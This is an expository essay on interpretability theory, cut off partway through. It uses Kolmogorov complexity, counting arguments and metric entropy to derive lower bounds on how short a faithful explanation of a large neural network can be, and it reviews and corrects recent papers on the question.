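# Lower bounds on how simple a faithful explanation of a large neural network can be

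## What an explanation of a network is, and two ways for it to be faithful

A neural network is a function that takes an input, such as an image or a passage of text, and computes an output, such as a label or a set of probabilities for the next word. Engineers choose a general form with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and a training procedure changes those numbers until the outputs are good. Nobody writes down the rule that the network ends up following. Large language models have billions of weights, and someone with access to them can inspect each one and repeat every multiplication, yet still be unable to predict what the network will do with an input that nobody has tried.

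Interpretability researchers look for explanations of networks that people can follow. A person can study a few books, but the file of weights is far longer, so a readable explanation must be much shorter than the weights. It is unclear whether an explanation that short can agree with the network on every possible input. A lower bound gives a partial answer by proving that no explanation below a certain length can do this, including explanations nobody has thought of yet.

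Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, doubted that a readable explanation is possible. They were criticizing mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a network into parts with identifiable jobs. They pointed out that the weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in short-term memory has to fit in about a kilobyte, or one paragraph. If someone did distil the weights into such an explanation, that might suggest that the model had never needed to be so big. They also cited a 2018 remark by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that if simple rules were enough to detect a pedestrian in an image, someone would have found them long before.

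This is a good reason for suspicion but not a proof, because a huge file can store a simple function. For example, someone could train a billion-parameter network to classify numbers as even or odd, and if the training succeeded, one line would explain it completely. The file is itself an explanation of sorts, so its size gives an upper bound on how long an explanation needs to be, but not a lower bound. A short explanation also need not yield a model that takes less compute to run, because short programs can take a very long time to run.

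In *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, Sarkar (2022) made the related argument that readers can absorb only so much, so as models grow, explanations have to compress them more and drop more detail. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, replied to doubts of this kind that networks are closed, deterministic systems built by people, and so should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists study anyway. That is a fair reason to keep trying, but it doesn't bear on how long an explanation must be, since knowing every step of a computation doesn't shorten the list of steps. To say more about length, we need to define "explanation" and "faithful".

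### Explanations as functions, and how to measure their length

The network computes a function $f$. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) defines an explanation as another function $g$, with the same input and output spaces, that approximates $f$ and that people can interpret. In practice, $g$ will be written as a text, such as a list of rules, a page of equations, or a small program. The text must let a reader work out a prediction for any input.

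Suzuki and Wang (2026) build this requirement into their definition of a completely faithful explanation in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*. Such an explanation is a string of characters from which a procedure, fixed in advance, can compute the network's behavior on every input to any desired precision. If the procedure were not fixed in advance, one could number all the networks in the world and offer "network 17" as a complete explanation of one of them. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the behavior to compute is the set of probabilities with which it picks them.

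Many interpretability researchers would find a purely predictive definition too weak. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi ask for explanations that are causal, mechanistic and falsifiable, so that a reader learns how the network arrives at its outputs. The weaker definition is an advantage for a lower bound, because if no text of a given length is enough to predict the outputs, no text of that length can both predict them and name their causes. Suzuki and Wang note that the same definition can also cover the network's internals if we append its internal states to its output.

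The same function can have a long text and a short one, so the natural measure is the shortest. The Kolmogorov complexity $K(g)$ of a function is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it on a fixed universal machine $U$, meaning a computer that can run any program:

$$K_U(g) = \min\{\,|p| : U(p,x) = g(x)\ \text{for all inputs } x\,\}.$$

The definition puts no limit on running time, but it does answer the objection that a long text can be easy to understand if it is regular. In Suzuki and Wang's example, the string 01 repeated a million times is two million characters long but easy to understand. A one-line loop prints it, so its Kolmogorov complexity is low.

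The number depends on the programming language, but only up to a point. Suppose one person writes explanations in Python and another in C. The second person can run anything the first has written by putting a Python interpreter, itself written in C, in front of it. The shortest C version is therefore longer than the shortest Python version by at most the length of that interpreter (plus a few bits to mark where it ends), and the same holds in reverse. So for any two universal machines

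$$|K_{U_1}(g) - K_{U_2}(g)| \le c,$$

where $c$ depends on the two machines and not on $g$. Rao, who credits the result to Solomonoff and Kolmogorov independently, describes $c$ in passing as a constant factor, but the inequality concerns a difference: a fixed number of extra bits.

Those extra bits for an interpreter are negligible next to a file of a hundred billion bits, but they may matter if the explanation has to fit in one book. A language could even include a single symbol that means "this particular network", so we have to choose the language before looking at the network. For human readers, the language is something like English and mathematics, plus whatever an educated person already knows. That background knowledge works like the interpreter, and it doesn't add to the length of an explanation as long as it is the same for every network we want to explain.

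No general procedure can calculate $K(g)$. The length of any program that computes $g$ is an upper bound on $K(g)$. For $f$, one such program is the file of weights with a little code to run it. Proving a lower bound takes a different kind of argument.

### Worst-case error and average error

Let $d(f(x), g(x))$ measure how far the explanation's prediction is from the network's output on an input $x$. There are two standard ways to turn these distances into one number. The worst-case error is the largest distance over all possible inputs (strictly the supremum, the least number that no distance exceeds):

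$$\mathcal{E}_\infty(f,g) = \sup_x d(f(x), g(x)).$$

The average error needs a probability distribution $D$, which gives each input $x$ a probability $D(x)$. Each distance then counts in proportion to how likely its input is (with an integral in place of the sum if inputs vary continuously):

$$\mathcal{E}_D(f,g) = \sum_x D(x)\,d(f(x), g(x)).$$

An explanation is faithful everywhere if its worst-case error is below a set tolerance, and faithful on a distribution if its average error is.

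An explanation can be faithful in one of these ways and not the other, as an example with only four inputs shows. Suppose a network reads two binary switches and outputs 1 only when both are on, and the proposed explanation is "it always outputs 0".

| Input | Probability under $D$ | Network $f$ | Explanation $g$ | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 0.300 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
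| 10 | 0.199 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 0.001 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The average error is 0.001, so the explanation is right 999 times in a thousand. But the worst-case error is 1, the maximum, and someone who flips both switches on purpose will find the explanation wrong every time.

The average error under any input distribution is at most the worst-case error, so a worst-case guarantee covers every distribution. The worst-case error is also the least upper bound on these averages, because a distribution can put all its weight on a single bad input. A guarantee on the average is weaker, because an average error of $\delta$ allows an error as large as $\delta/p$ on an input of probability $p$, which places little or no limit on the error for rare inputs.

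Nearly all inputs to a language model are rare. One of the models in *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) reads text as a sequence of tokens, or word pieces, from a vocabulary of 100,278. It has more than $10^{5000}$ possible inputs of a thousand tokens, and hardly any of them will ever occur. Hendrycks and Hiscott worry about such inputs because, they argue, compressing a model drops its edge cases, which are often where the risks arise. Whether a small average error is good enough for overseeing an AI system depends a good deal on who chooses the inputs.

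### Two curves

Length and error trade against each other, and one can read the trade from either side. Fix a budget of $k$ bits and ask for the least error that any explanation within the budget can reach:

$$\varepsilon_f(k) = \min\{\,\mathcal{E}(f,g) : K(g) \le k\,\}.$$

Or fix a tolerance $\delta$ and ask for the fewest bits that reach it:

$$\kappa_f(\delta) = \min\{\,k : \text{some } g \text{ with } K(g)\le k \text{ has } \mathcal{E}(f,g)\le\delta\,\}.$$

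Here $\mathcal{E}$ can be either the worst-case or the average error, so each network has one pair of curves for worst-case error and another for average error under each distribution. Each curve in a pair determines the other because, as Rao shows, $\varepsilon_f(k) \le \delta$ holds exactly when $k \ge \kappa_f(\delta)$. Both curves are non-increasing, since a larger budget or a looser tolerance still allows every explanation that was allowed before.

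In a toy language for functions of two switches, the program 00 means "always output 0", 01 means "always output 1", and a 1 followed by four more bits lists the four outputs in order. A constant function therefore takes two bits, and any function can be written in five. For the network in the table, the smallest worst-case error is 1 at two, three and four bits, and drops to 0 at five. The smallest average error is already 0.001 at two bits. If the tolerated error is 0.01, an explanation therefore needs two bits to be faithful on the distribution and five to be faithful everywhere.

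These curves are older than the debate about explaining AI. Vereshchagin and Vitányi, in *Rate Distortion and Denoising of Individual Data Using Kolmogorov complexity*, study them for individual strings of data, with "distortion" in place of error, and trace the idea to a function that Kolmogorov proposed. They also prove that, under mild conditions on the distortion measure, the curves of individual strings can take roughly every shape that the basic constraints permit, which matters for networks. A network's worst-case curve $\kappa_f$ starts at $K(f)$ when the tolerance is zero, since only $f$ itself makes no error anywhere. Rao and Suzuki and Wang both prove theorems about this end of the curve. How steeply the curve then falls is a separate question. A network with an enormous $K(f)$ might still have a book-length explanation with a small error, or it might have no useful explanation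 much shorter than its weights.

### How many bits a person can use

Rao writes $k_{human}$ for the length of the longest explanation a person can cope with, but doesn't give it a value. One rough estimate is the length of a 100,000-word book, which is 4.8 million bits of plain text at six characters per word (including the space and some punctuation) and eight bits per character.

Most of those bits are redundant, because English is easy to predict. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, Shannon (1951) had people guess a text letter by letter. In one run the subject guessed 79 of 102 characters correctly on the first try. From such experiments he estimated that each letter adds about one bit of information once the reader has seen the previous hundred or so. At that rate the book needs only 0.6 million bits.

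Language models get similar results on the same guessing game. In *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026) ran one over 925 short stories and measured 2.56 nats, or about 3.7 bits, per token. At three to four characters per token, that is again about one bit per character. The figure is probably too high for a whole book, because Scheibner and colleagues found that on ordinary web text the number of bits per character was still falling slowly at around ten thousand characters of context, with no sign of a plateau.

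A book therefore contains between half a million and five million bits, depending on how one counts. "A few million bits" is a lenient limit for a human-sized explanation, several hundred times the size of the paragraph that Hendrycks and Hiscott had in mind.

A network with 70 billion parameters, each rounded to one of sixteen values, takes four bits per parameter, or $2.8\times10^{11}$ bits in all. That is about 58,000 books of plain text. *Topic Modeling the Reading and Writing Behavior of Information Foragers* (2019) estimates a lifetime's reading at 7,280 books, based on two books a week for seventy years. The most extreme reader it reports, the British prime minister William Gladstone, claimed to have read 22,000.

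In an appendix, Suzuki and Wang use reading speed to estimate how long a person would take to read a model's parameters. They assume 238 words a minute, the average for non-fiction that Brysbaert (2019) derived from 190 studies in *How many words do we read per minute?*. At 4.6 characters per word, a person reading day and night would get through about 4 billion bits in a year. A 7-billion-parameter model, which they call extremely small by the standards of 2026, takes 28 billion bits at four bits per parameter, so reading it would take seven years. The 70-billion-parameter model would take seventy years.

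This overstates how much a reader can take in. The total of 4 billion counts each letter as seven bits, but a letter of English carries only about one, and a file of weights has far less redundancy. Direct estimates of human throughput are much lower. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports Zheng and Meister's figure of about 10 bits a second for everything a person does, and about 39 bits a second for speech across 17 languages. The larger model would take roughly 890 years at the first rate and 230 at the second. Sauerbrei and Pruszynski have objected that the 10-bit limit appears to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement. Studying an explanation takes deliberate thought, so the figure can still be used here.

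Human memory sets an even tighter limit. The record for reciting digits of pi is 70,000 digits, or at most 233 thousand bits. Suzuki and Wang use this record because the digits have no easily found pattern.

| Item | Bits |
|---|---|
| One kilobyte, about a paragraph | 8 thousand |
| Record for memorized digits of pi | 233 thousand |
| 100,000-word book, at one bit per character | 600 thousand |
| The same book as plain text | 4.8 million |
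| A year of nonstop reading, at seven bits per character | 4 billion |
| 7-billion-parameter model, at 4 bits each | 28 billion |
| 70-billion-parameter model, at 4 bits each | 280 billion |
| One terabyte of weights | 8 trillion |

Dividing an explanation among many people helps only if they can use the pieces separately, and each piece must still be small enough for one person to understand. A thousand readers could finish the 58,000 volumes within a year or so, at 58 volumes each. But in a standard dense network nearly every weight affects nearly every output, so no reader could predict anything from their share alone.

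Suzuki and Wang treat shortness as necessary for interpretability but not sufficient. Necessity is enough for an impossibility proof, because if no short explanation exists, no understandable one does either. But an explanation can fit the budget without being understandable. For example, "the ratio of a circle's circumference to its diameter" is a short and complete description of all the digits of pi. The record holder for reciting pi understood that description and still had to learn the 70,000 digits by heart.

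## Counting arguments: why a short description must miss something

There are two strings of one bit, four strings of two bits, and $2^i$ strings of $i$ bits. Adding them up from the empty string to length $k$ gives

$$1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + 2^k = 2^{k+1} - 1.$$

A program computes at most one function, so at most $2^{k+1}-1$ functions have a description of $k$ bits or fewer. If a collection contains more functions than that, some of them need a longer description.

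There are $2^{2^n}$ functions that read $n$ on-off switches and output 0 or 1, because the switches have $2^n$ settings and a function can give either output for each. Listing a function's outputs in order takes $2^n$ bits. Most functions have no description much shorter than this list, because fewer than one in a thousand have one that is at least 11 bits shorter. This holds for any description language fixed in advance, since the count doesn't depend on what the descriptions mean. However, the count doesn't identify any specific function that lacks a short description.

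### At least one wrong input

Rao's Complexity Gap Theorem concerns a single function $f$, which could be a trained network. If a function $g$ satisfies $K(g) < K(f) - c$ for a certain constant $c$, then $g$ differs from $f$ on at least one input. Suppose instead that $g$ agreed with $f$ on every input. The shortest program for $g$, of length $K(g)$, would then also compute $f$, so $K(f)$ would be no larger than $K(g)$, which contradicts the assumption. The constant is unnecessary if both lengths are measured in the same language.

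A description too short to be exact may still be wrong on only one input. Imagine a network that takes the positions of 1,000 switches as input and outputs whether an even number of them are on, except at one setting, chosen by tossing 1,000 coins, where it gives the opposite answer. An exact description has to include that setting, which takes about 1,000 bits on top of the line or so that explains even and odd. Leaving the setting out gives a much shorter description that is wrong on one input in $2^{1000}$. The theorem applies equally to this description and to one that is wrong nearly everywhere.

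The size of the gap does reveal something about the number of errors. If $g$ is wrong on $m$ inputs, one can turn it into an exact description of $f$ by adding a list of those inputs with the correct answers. When an input takes $b$ bits to write and an answer takes $a$ bits, this gives

$$K(f) \le K(g) + m(a+b) + \text{small terms},$$

so $m$ is at least about $(K(f)-K(g))/(a+b)$.

Suppose that an exact description of a 70-billion-parameter language model's most likely next token takes all $2.8\times10^{11}$ bits of the file. Specifying a thousand-token input from a vocabulary of 100,278 takes about 16,600 bits, and specifying the next token takes another 17. A book-length explanation would then have to be wrong on at least 17 million inputs of that length. But there are more than $10^{5000}$ such inputs, so the bound allows for an explanation that people could use for centuries without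 encountering a mistake.

Rao also shows that any explanation shorter than $K(f)$ has a worst-case error at least as large as the smallest distance between an output of $f$ and any different output. If the outputs are labels and any wrong label counts as an error of 1, every such explanation has a worst-case error of 1, the maximum. If the outputs vary continuously, as probabilities do, different outputs can be arbitrarily close, so the lower bound is zero and a shorter explanation might differ from the network only in the tenth decimal place.

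### Random functions

To rule out good approximations as well, we have to repeat the count while allowing some errors. Say that an explanation approximates a function if it gives the wrong answer on fewer than a quarter of the inputs. Each explanation can now approximate many functions, so we need to work out how many.

Write $N = 2^n$ for the number of inputs. Imagine going through them and marking each as an error with probability 1/4. Any particular pattern with at most $N/4$ errors comes up with probability at least

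$$\left(\tfrac14\right)^{N/4}\left(\tfrac34\right)^{3N/4} = 2^{-H(1/4)N},$$

where $H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ is the binary entropy, and $H(1/4)$ is about 0.811. The probabilities of all these patterns add up to at most 1, so there can be no more than $2^{0.811N}$ of them. Each explanation therefore serves at most $2^{0.811N}$ functions.

All explanations of $k$ bits or fewer together serve at most $2^{k+1}\cdot 2^{0.811N}$ of the $2^N$ functions. That is a share of at most $2^{k+1-0.189N}$, which is tiny unless $k$ is close to $0.189N$. So if someone fills in the table of $f$ by tossing coins, then with probability at least $1-2^{-n}$

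$$\varepsilon_f(k) \ge \tfrac14 \quad\text{for all } k \le 0.189\cdot 2^n - n - 1,$$

where $\varepsilon_f$ is the smallest average error and every input counts equally.

Rao states the same conclusion for budgets up to $2^n - n - O(1)$ bits, which is almost the full table. The proof in the paper's first version uses Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that a sum of coin tosses strays far from its average, to show that a fixed explanation matches a random function on three quarters of the inputs with probability at most $e^{-N/8}$, or about $2^{-0.18N}$. It then multiplies this bound by the number of explanations. This method is sound and gives nearly the result above, with 0.180 in place of 0.189. But at $k \approx N$ the product is about $2^{0.82N}$, and the proof incorrectly bounds it by $2^{-n}$.

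The mistake affects the theorem as well as the proof. For any function, an explanation can list the answers for 60% of the inputs and record only the more common answer among the other 40%. That answer is right for at least half of the remaining inputs, so the explanation is wrong on at most 20% of all inputs. It takes about $0.6N$ bits, well within the range where the theorem gives an error of at least 25%.

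A better way to save bits is to put the inputs into groups of three and record only the majority answer in each group. If the answers are random, all three agree in a quarter of the groups, and in the rest the recorded answer is wrong for one of the three inputs. This method uses $N/3$ bits and has an average error of 1/4.

Encoding the whole table at once gives the best possible saving. A random collection of slightly more than $2^{0.189N}$ functions can serve every function, since each member serves about $2^{0.811N}$ functions and the extra members allow for overlaps. A short program can find the first such collection by exhaustive search. An explanation of $f$ then only has to give the number of a member that serves $f$, which takes about $0.189N$ bits. By the earlier count, no method can use noticeably fewer bits for most functions.

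Information theorists describe this limit with the rate-distortion function, the fewest bits that allow a stated average error. They usually define it per item of data, for items from a random source and with very many items encoded together. For fair coin tosses and an error $\delta$ of at most one half, it is

$$R(\delta) = 1 - H(\delta).$$

With 20 switches, the full table has 1,048,576 entries, and the function gives these lengths:

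| Share of inputs with a wrong answer | Bits per input | Total bits for 20 switches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,048,576 |
| 1% | 0.919 | 964,000 |
| 10% | 0.531 | 557,000 |
| 25% | 0.189 | 198,000 |
| 40% | 0.029 | 30,000 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |

A million bits would still fit in a book, but each additional switch doubles the table. At 30 switches, a book of five million bits can hold less than half a percent of the table, and even the best possible book would be wrong on about 46% of inputs. At 40 switches it would be wrong on 49.9%, almost as often as a coin toss. A random function of 40 switches therefore has no useful human-sized explanation, even if the explanation only has to be accurate on average.

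Rao suggests that complex AI systems may behave like random functions in certain regions of their input space. The file of weights limits how large such a region can be, because the file is a description of the network. A network stored in $2.8\times10^{11}$ bits can match a typical table of random bits on at most about that many inputs, which is the number of settings of 38 input bits with the rest of the input held fixed. A region that large would be more than a person could understand. But this is only a limit on what the network could do, and it gives no reason to think that training produces such random behavior.

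Tasks that interest people probably lie between the even-or-odd rule and the table filled in by coin tosses. In *The Complexity of Information Extraction*, Abu-Mostafa (1986) studied yes-or-no problems on natural data, such as pattern recognition, and concluded that they are partially random in Kolmogorov's sense. A network's answers also tend to change gradually with its inputs, unlike the entries of a random table. Rao has separate theorems for functions whose rate of change is limited.

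### Inputs that never occur

The random-function result concerns average error, but it applies only to functions that are complicated on the inputs that count toward the average. Rao also states a lemma that, for every function $f$, any explanation with fewer than $K(f)$ bits has error above zero, both in the worst case and on average.

The lemma is correct for worst-case error. If $k$ is below $K(f)$, no function with a description of $k$ bits or fewer is $f$, so each has positive worst-case error. There are only finitely many such functions, so the smallest of these errors is also positive.

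The lemma fails for average error when the distribution $D$ leaves out the inputs on which $f$ is complicated. Suppose $f$ outputs 0 when the first switch is off and takes its outputs from a table filled in by coin tosses when the switch is on. Its complexity is about $2^{n-1}$ bits, half the size of the full table. If the first switch is never on under $D$, the explanation "it always outputs 0" has an average error of zero.

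For distributions of this kind, the proof replaces $f$ with a function $f'$ that agrees with $f$ on the inputs that can occur and is simple elsewhere. It then relies on the claim that a short description of $f'$, together with the information needed to correct its outputs on the other inputs, would describe $f$ in fewer than $K(f)$ bits. But in the example, the corrections are the entire half of the table filled in by coin tosses, so they take as many bits as the replacement saved, and there is no contradiction.

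The lemma also holds if there are finitely many inputs and each has some probability, but the error it guarantees can be as small as the probability of the rarest input. A large $K(f)$ therefore doesn't by itself show that an explanation with a small average error must be long. Rao has other theorems for explanations that need to hold only locally or under a particular distribution.

### An inequality about good answers

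Suzuki and Wang instead derive a bound from the task the AI performs. If an AI correctly answers questions whose answers follow no short rule, a complete explanation of the AI must contain those answers in some form.

In slides for a May 2026 talk, Suzuki and Wang begin with three trivial cases where a complete explanation is easy to give. An AI that replies "I am an AI" to every question has a one-line explanation, but the AI is useless. An AI whose task is to repeat the prompt also has a one-line explanation and performs perfectly, but its task is too simple to be interesting. Any AI can be explained completely by its source code and weights, but nobody can read them. Suzuki and Wang prove that every completely faithful explanation has one of these three drawbacks. They call the result a quadrilemma because a complex environment, good performance, a short explanation and complete faithfulness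 can't all be combined.

Let $x$ be a prompt and $y$ the right answer to it. The AI produces $y$ with probability $Q(y\mid x)$. Let $e_x$ be a text from which a fixed procedure can compute the AI's probabilities for all answers to this one prompt, and let $\ell(e_x)$ be its length in bits. Then

$$-\log_2 Q(y\mid x) + \ell(e_x) + 2\log_2(\ell(e_x)+1) \ \ge\ C(y\mid x) - c.$$

The leftmost term is the log loss, a standard penalty for giving the right answer too little probability. The loss is zero if the AI is certain of the right answer, one bit if it gives that answer a probability of 1/2, and ten bits if it gives it 1/1,024.

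The length $\ell(e_x)$ is the number of characters times the bits per character, which is 7 for plain English text. With a larger alphabet, the text would need fewer characters but more bits for each. The logarithmic term after it is small, about 40 bits for an explanation of a million bits.

On the right-hand side, $C(y\mid x)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints $y$ when given $x$. This is a version of Kolmogorov complexity for answers instead of functions, and it depends on the question and the correct answer, not on the AI. The constant $c$ depends on the programming language and the procedure for reading explanations, but is the same for every AI, prompt and answer.

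The inequality holds for each prompt and answer, so it also holds on average. If the environment draws prompts and right answers from a probability distribution, the expected log loss plus the expected explanation length is at least the expected complexity of the right answers, up to the same small terms.

The proof builds a program that prints $y$ from two pieces. One is the explanation, from which the program computes the probability of every possible answer. The other is a code for $y$, which Suzuki and Wang construct with Shannon–Fano–Elias coding. This method places the possible answers side by side on a line from 0 to 1, gives each a stretch as wide as its probability, and identifies an answer by a binary fraction that falls inside its stretch. Narrower stretches need more digits, and in their version the code takes at most four digits more than $-\log_2 Q(y\mid x)$.

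To recover $y$, the program recomputes the stretches from the explanation and checks which one contains the fraction. The explanation, the code and a fixed decoder together form a program that prints $y$ when given $x$. No such program can be shorter than $C(y\mid x)$, which gives the inequality. The logarithmic term counts the bits needed to mark where the explanation ends and the code begins.

For example, suppose the right answer is a random 100-bit password, and the AI produces it with probability 1/2. The log loss is one bit, so an explanation of what the AI does on this prompt needs about 99 bits, less the small terms, which is practically the whole password.

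### How long the inequality makes an explanation

For a single prompt, the required length is small. As *Algorithmic Information Theory* (2015) notes, a program can always print a string by quoting it, so the complexity of an answer can't be much greater than its length. An answer of 1,000 words takes about 48,000 bits as plain text, a hundredth of the length of a book. The inequality therefore doesn't rule out a human-sized explanation of what the AI does on one prompt unless the answer is as long as a book.

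An explanation of the whole AI has to cover every prompt. Suzuki and Wang observe that, up to a constant, it must be at least as long as the explanation required for any one prompt. This only raises the minimum to the length of the longest answer. To get a larger number, one can apply their inequality to many prompts at once, by treating a list of $m$ prompts as one long prompt and the list of right answers as one long answer. If the AI answers each prompt independently, its log losses add up, while the explanation $e$ of the whole AI appears only once:

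$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log_2 Q(y_i\mid x_i) + \ell(e) + \text{small terms} \ \ge\ C(y_1,\dots,y_m\mid x_1,\dots,x_m).$$

Suppose a million prompts each ask for the access code of a different door, and the codes are independent random strings of 100 bits. By the count at the start of this section, almost no such list of codes can be output by a program much shorter than $10^8$ bits. An AI that has memorized the list has a log loss near zero, so a complete explanation of it needs about $10^8$ bits, or twenty books of plain text. If the AI instead gives each correct code a probability of 1/2, the log losses add up to a million bits, and the explanation still needs about 99 million bits.

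The lower bound depends on the codes staying the same. Suppose instead that the right answer to each prompt is a sequence of 100 coin tosses, made afresh every time someone asks. A typical answer still has a complexity of about 100 bits, but nobody can predict the tosses, so the best an AI can do is give each sequence a probability of $2^{-100}$. Its log loss is then 100 bits per prompt, which accounts for everything on the right-hand side, so the inequality puts no lower limit on the explanation. This is correct, because "all sequences are equally likely" explains this AI completely.

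Most environments mix fixed content with chance. The amount of chance is the conditional entropy $H(Y\mid X)$, which is the average log loss of an AI that knows the true probabilities. No AI can have a lower average log loss, and the average complexity of the answers is also at least the entropy, up to small terms. Suzuki and Wang point out that the inequality would not constrain the explanation if the entropy replaced the complexity, so only the excess of complexity over entropy can force an explanation to be long.

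Their Proposition 7 shows that the excess can be arbitrarily large. Its example is an environment with a single prompt and a single fixed answer, chosen so that no short program prints it. The entropy is zero because the answer never varies, but the answer's complexity can be any number of bits. Because this environment has only one prompt, the example doesn't show how large the excess typically is.

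The excess also has an upper limit. If the environment's true probabilities are computable, an AI that predicts with them has an average log loss equal to the entropy. By the inequality, the excess then can't be larger than the length of the shortest description of those probabilities, again up to small terms. A long explanation is therefore unavoidable only to the extent that the task has fixed content that no short rule can produce and the AI has learned that content.

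Language plausibly contains a lot of information that follows no short rule, such as birth dates and place names, and large models know a great many of these facts. But Suzuki and Wang accept that there is little hope of computing the expected complexity of the right answers for a real task, so they argue from history. Because no system generated text well enough until large language models arrived, they hypothesize that a short program is unlikely to be able to do it. The history shows only that people failed to find a short program that ran fast enough on the computers they had, whereas Kolmogorov complexity also counts slower programs.

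### Approximate explanations and running time

Suzuki and Wang's inequality applies only to completely faithful explanations. Requiring an explanation to give every probability to any precision can make it very long for no practical benefit, as they show when they consider another measure of an environment's complexity.

One measure of the environment's complexity is the length of the shortest program that computes its probabilities. An AI with a shorter explanation than this can't match those probabilities exactly, so it can't reach the lowest possible log loss (provided that every prompt can occur), but it may come extremely close. Suzuki and Wang start with a simple formula for the probabilities of the answers and move a tiny amount $\delta$ of probability from one answer to another that is enormously complex. Anyone with a program for the new probabilities could find the complex answer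 by going through the answers in order until they reached the one whose probability had gone up. The program must therefore be nearly as long as the shortest one that prints that answer. Yet the log loss of an AI that uses the simple formula exceeds the minimum only by an amount proportional to $\delta^2$, which can be as small as one likes. The gap theorem has the same weakness, because there too a large difference in complexity can come from a difference in behavior that nobody would notice.

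Suzuki and Wang list the restriction to complete faithfulness as a limitation and leave approximate explanations to future work, but their theorem already partly covers them. An approximate explanation still gives some set of probabilities, so it is a completely faithful explanation of an imaginary AI with exactly those probabilities, and the inequality applies to that AI. If the imaginary AI's log loss is on average $\delta$ bits per prompt higher than the real AI's, the minimum length falls by $\delta$ bits for each prompt.

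For the million access codes, an explanation that loses ten bits per code still needs about 90 million bits. One that fits in a book of 4.8 million bits loses at least 95 of the 100 bits per code on average, so it is hardly better than guessing. The lower bound holds for average error over the million prompts as well as for the worst case, because the complexity is spread over all the prompts rather than confined to a single rare input, as it was in the even-or-odd example.

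The other limitation Suzuki and Wang mention is running time. The shortest descriptions of random functions can be very slow to use. With 20 switches, a description of 198,000 bits can be right on three quarters of the inputs, but it only gives the number of one function in a vast collection. To use it by the method above, a reader would first have to find the collection by checking $2^{1{,}048{,}576}$ functions. Listing three quarters of the answers would take four times as many bits, but the reader could look them up immediately.

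Lower bounds that ignore running time still apply to human readers, because a text too short for a reader with unlimited time is also too short for a person. But the shortest explanation a person could apply within a lifetime may be much longer than these bounds require. Suzuki and Wang suggest studying tasks that provably take a long time to compute. They note that language models and image generators reuse the same parameters repeatedly, so they perform even more computational steps than they have parameters. A network could therefore have a short complete description and still be impossible for a person to predict by hand, and counting descriptions would not detect this.

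## Metric entropy: how many bits a class of functions needs

A network whose output changes gradually with its input should be easier to explain than a random table, because one prediction can cover many similar inputs.

The simplest example is the class of Lipschitz functions, whose output changes by at most a fixed constant $L$ times the change in the input. There are infinitely many of them, so we can no longer get a useful bound by comparing the number of functions with the number of descriptions. But if we allow an explanation to be off by some tolerance, it covers every function within that tolerance, and we can count how many explanations are needed to cover the whole class.

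### Covering a class with balls

Take a function class $\mathcal F$, and let the distance between two functions be the largest difference between their outputs on any input. The ball of radius $\delta$ around a function $g$ then contains exactly those functions that $g$ explains with a worst-case error of at most $\delta$. The covering number $N(\mathcal F,\delta)$ is the smallest number of such balls that together contain all of $\mathcal F$, and the metric entropy is its logarithm:

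$$H(\mathcal F,\delta) = \log_2 N(\mathcal F,\delta).$$

Conversely, the entropy number $\varepsilon_m(\mathcal F)$ is the smallest radius at which $2^m$ balls can cover the class (strictly, the infimum of such radii). Liu and Shen (2026), in *Uniform Approximation for Operator Learning on Compact Sets*, allow only $2^{m-1}$ balls in their definition, which shifts the index by one.

The definitions also work for sets of numbers. A ball of radius $\delta$ covers a length of $2\delta$, so $2^m$ balls can cover an interval of length $M$ if $\delta$ is at least $M/2^{m+1}$. Each extra bit halves the error. Mao and Xu (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Really Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?*, use this example to show that dimension alone doesn't determine the number of bits, since a long enough interval needs more bits than a high-dimensional cube.

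Finski (2026), in *Metric entropy of the space of holomorphic functions*, traces the idea to Kolmogorov and describes how he used it early on to simplify part of a proof by Vitushkin. The proof showed that some smooth functions of several variables can't be built by combining smooth functions of fewer variables. Roughly, specifying the functions of several variables takes more bits than specifying the combinations.

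The same reasoning limits explanations. A description language assigns a function $\phi(y)$ to each string $y$ of $m$ bits. Mao and Xu prove that the best possible language has a worst error over the class of exactly

$$\inf_{\phi}\ \sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\ \min_{y\in\{0,1\}^m} \|f-\phi(y)\| = \varepsilon_m(\mathcal F).$$

No language can have a worst-case error below $\varepsilon_m$. Let $r$ be the largest error under a language $\phi$ when each $f$ in the class gets its best string. Every $f$ then lies within $r$ of one of the $2^m$ functions $\phi(y)$, so $2^m$ balls of radius $r$ cover the class and $r$ is at least $\varepsilon_m$. Conversely, $2^m$ balls of any radius above $\varepsilon_m$ can cover the class. A language in which each string stands for the center of one ball has worst-case error no larger than the radius, so the error can come as close to $\varepsilon_m$ as we like.

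Like the earlier counts, this one holds for any language fixed in advance. Allowing texts shorter than $m$ bits as well at most doubles the number of texts, which lowers the bound by at most one bit.

A file of weights is a string of bits too. Lanthaler (2024), in *Operator Learning of Lipschitz Operators*, uses this to bound the size of networks: any architecture that can come within $\delta$ of every member of a class must store at least $H(\mathcal F,\delta)$ bits, whatever activation function its units use. (If we count adjustable numbers instead of bits, n-widths play a similar role.)

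### Tents on a grid

To get a lower bound for Lipschitz functions, we need many of them that are far apart from one another. Suppose an input consists of $d$ numbers between 0 and 1, the distance between two inputs is the largest difference in any coordinate, and $L=1$. Each function's output can then vary by at most 1 over the whole cube of inputs.

Cut the cube into $m^d$ cells with sides of length $1/m$. In each cell, put a tent that is zero on the boundary and rises with slope 1 to a height of $1/(2m)$ at the center. Then choose for each cell whether its tent points up or down. If $c_j$ is the center of cell $j$ and $s_j$ is $+1$ or $-1$, the function is

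$$f_s(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{m^d} s_j \max\left(0,\ \tfrac{1}{2m} - \|x-c_j\|_\infty\right).$$

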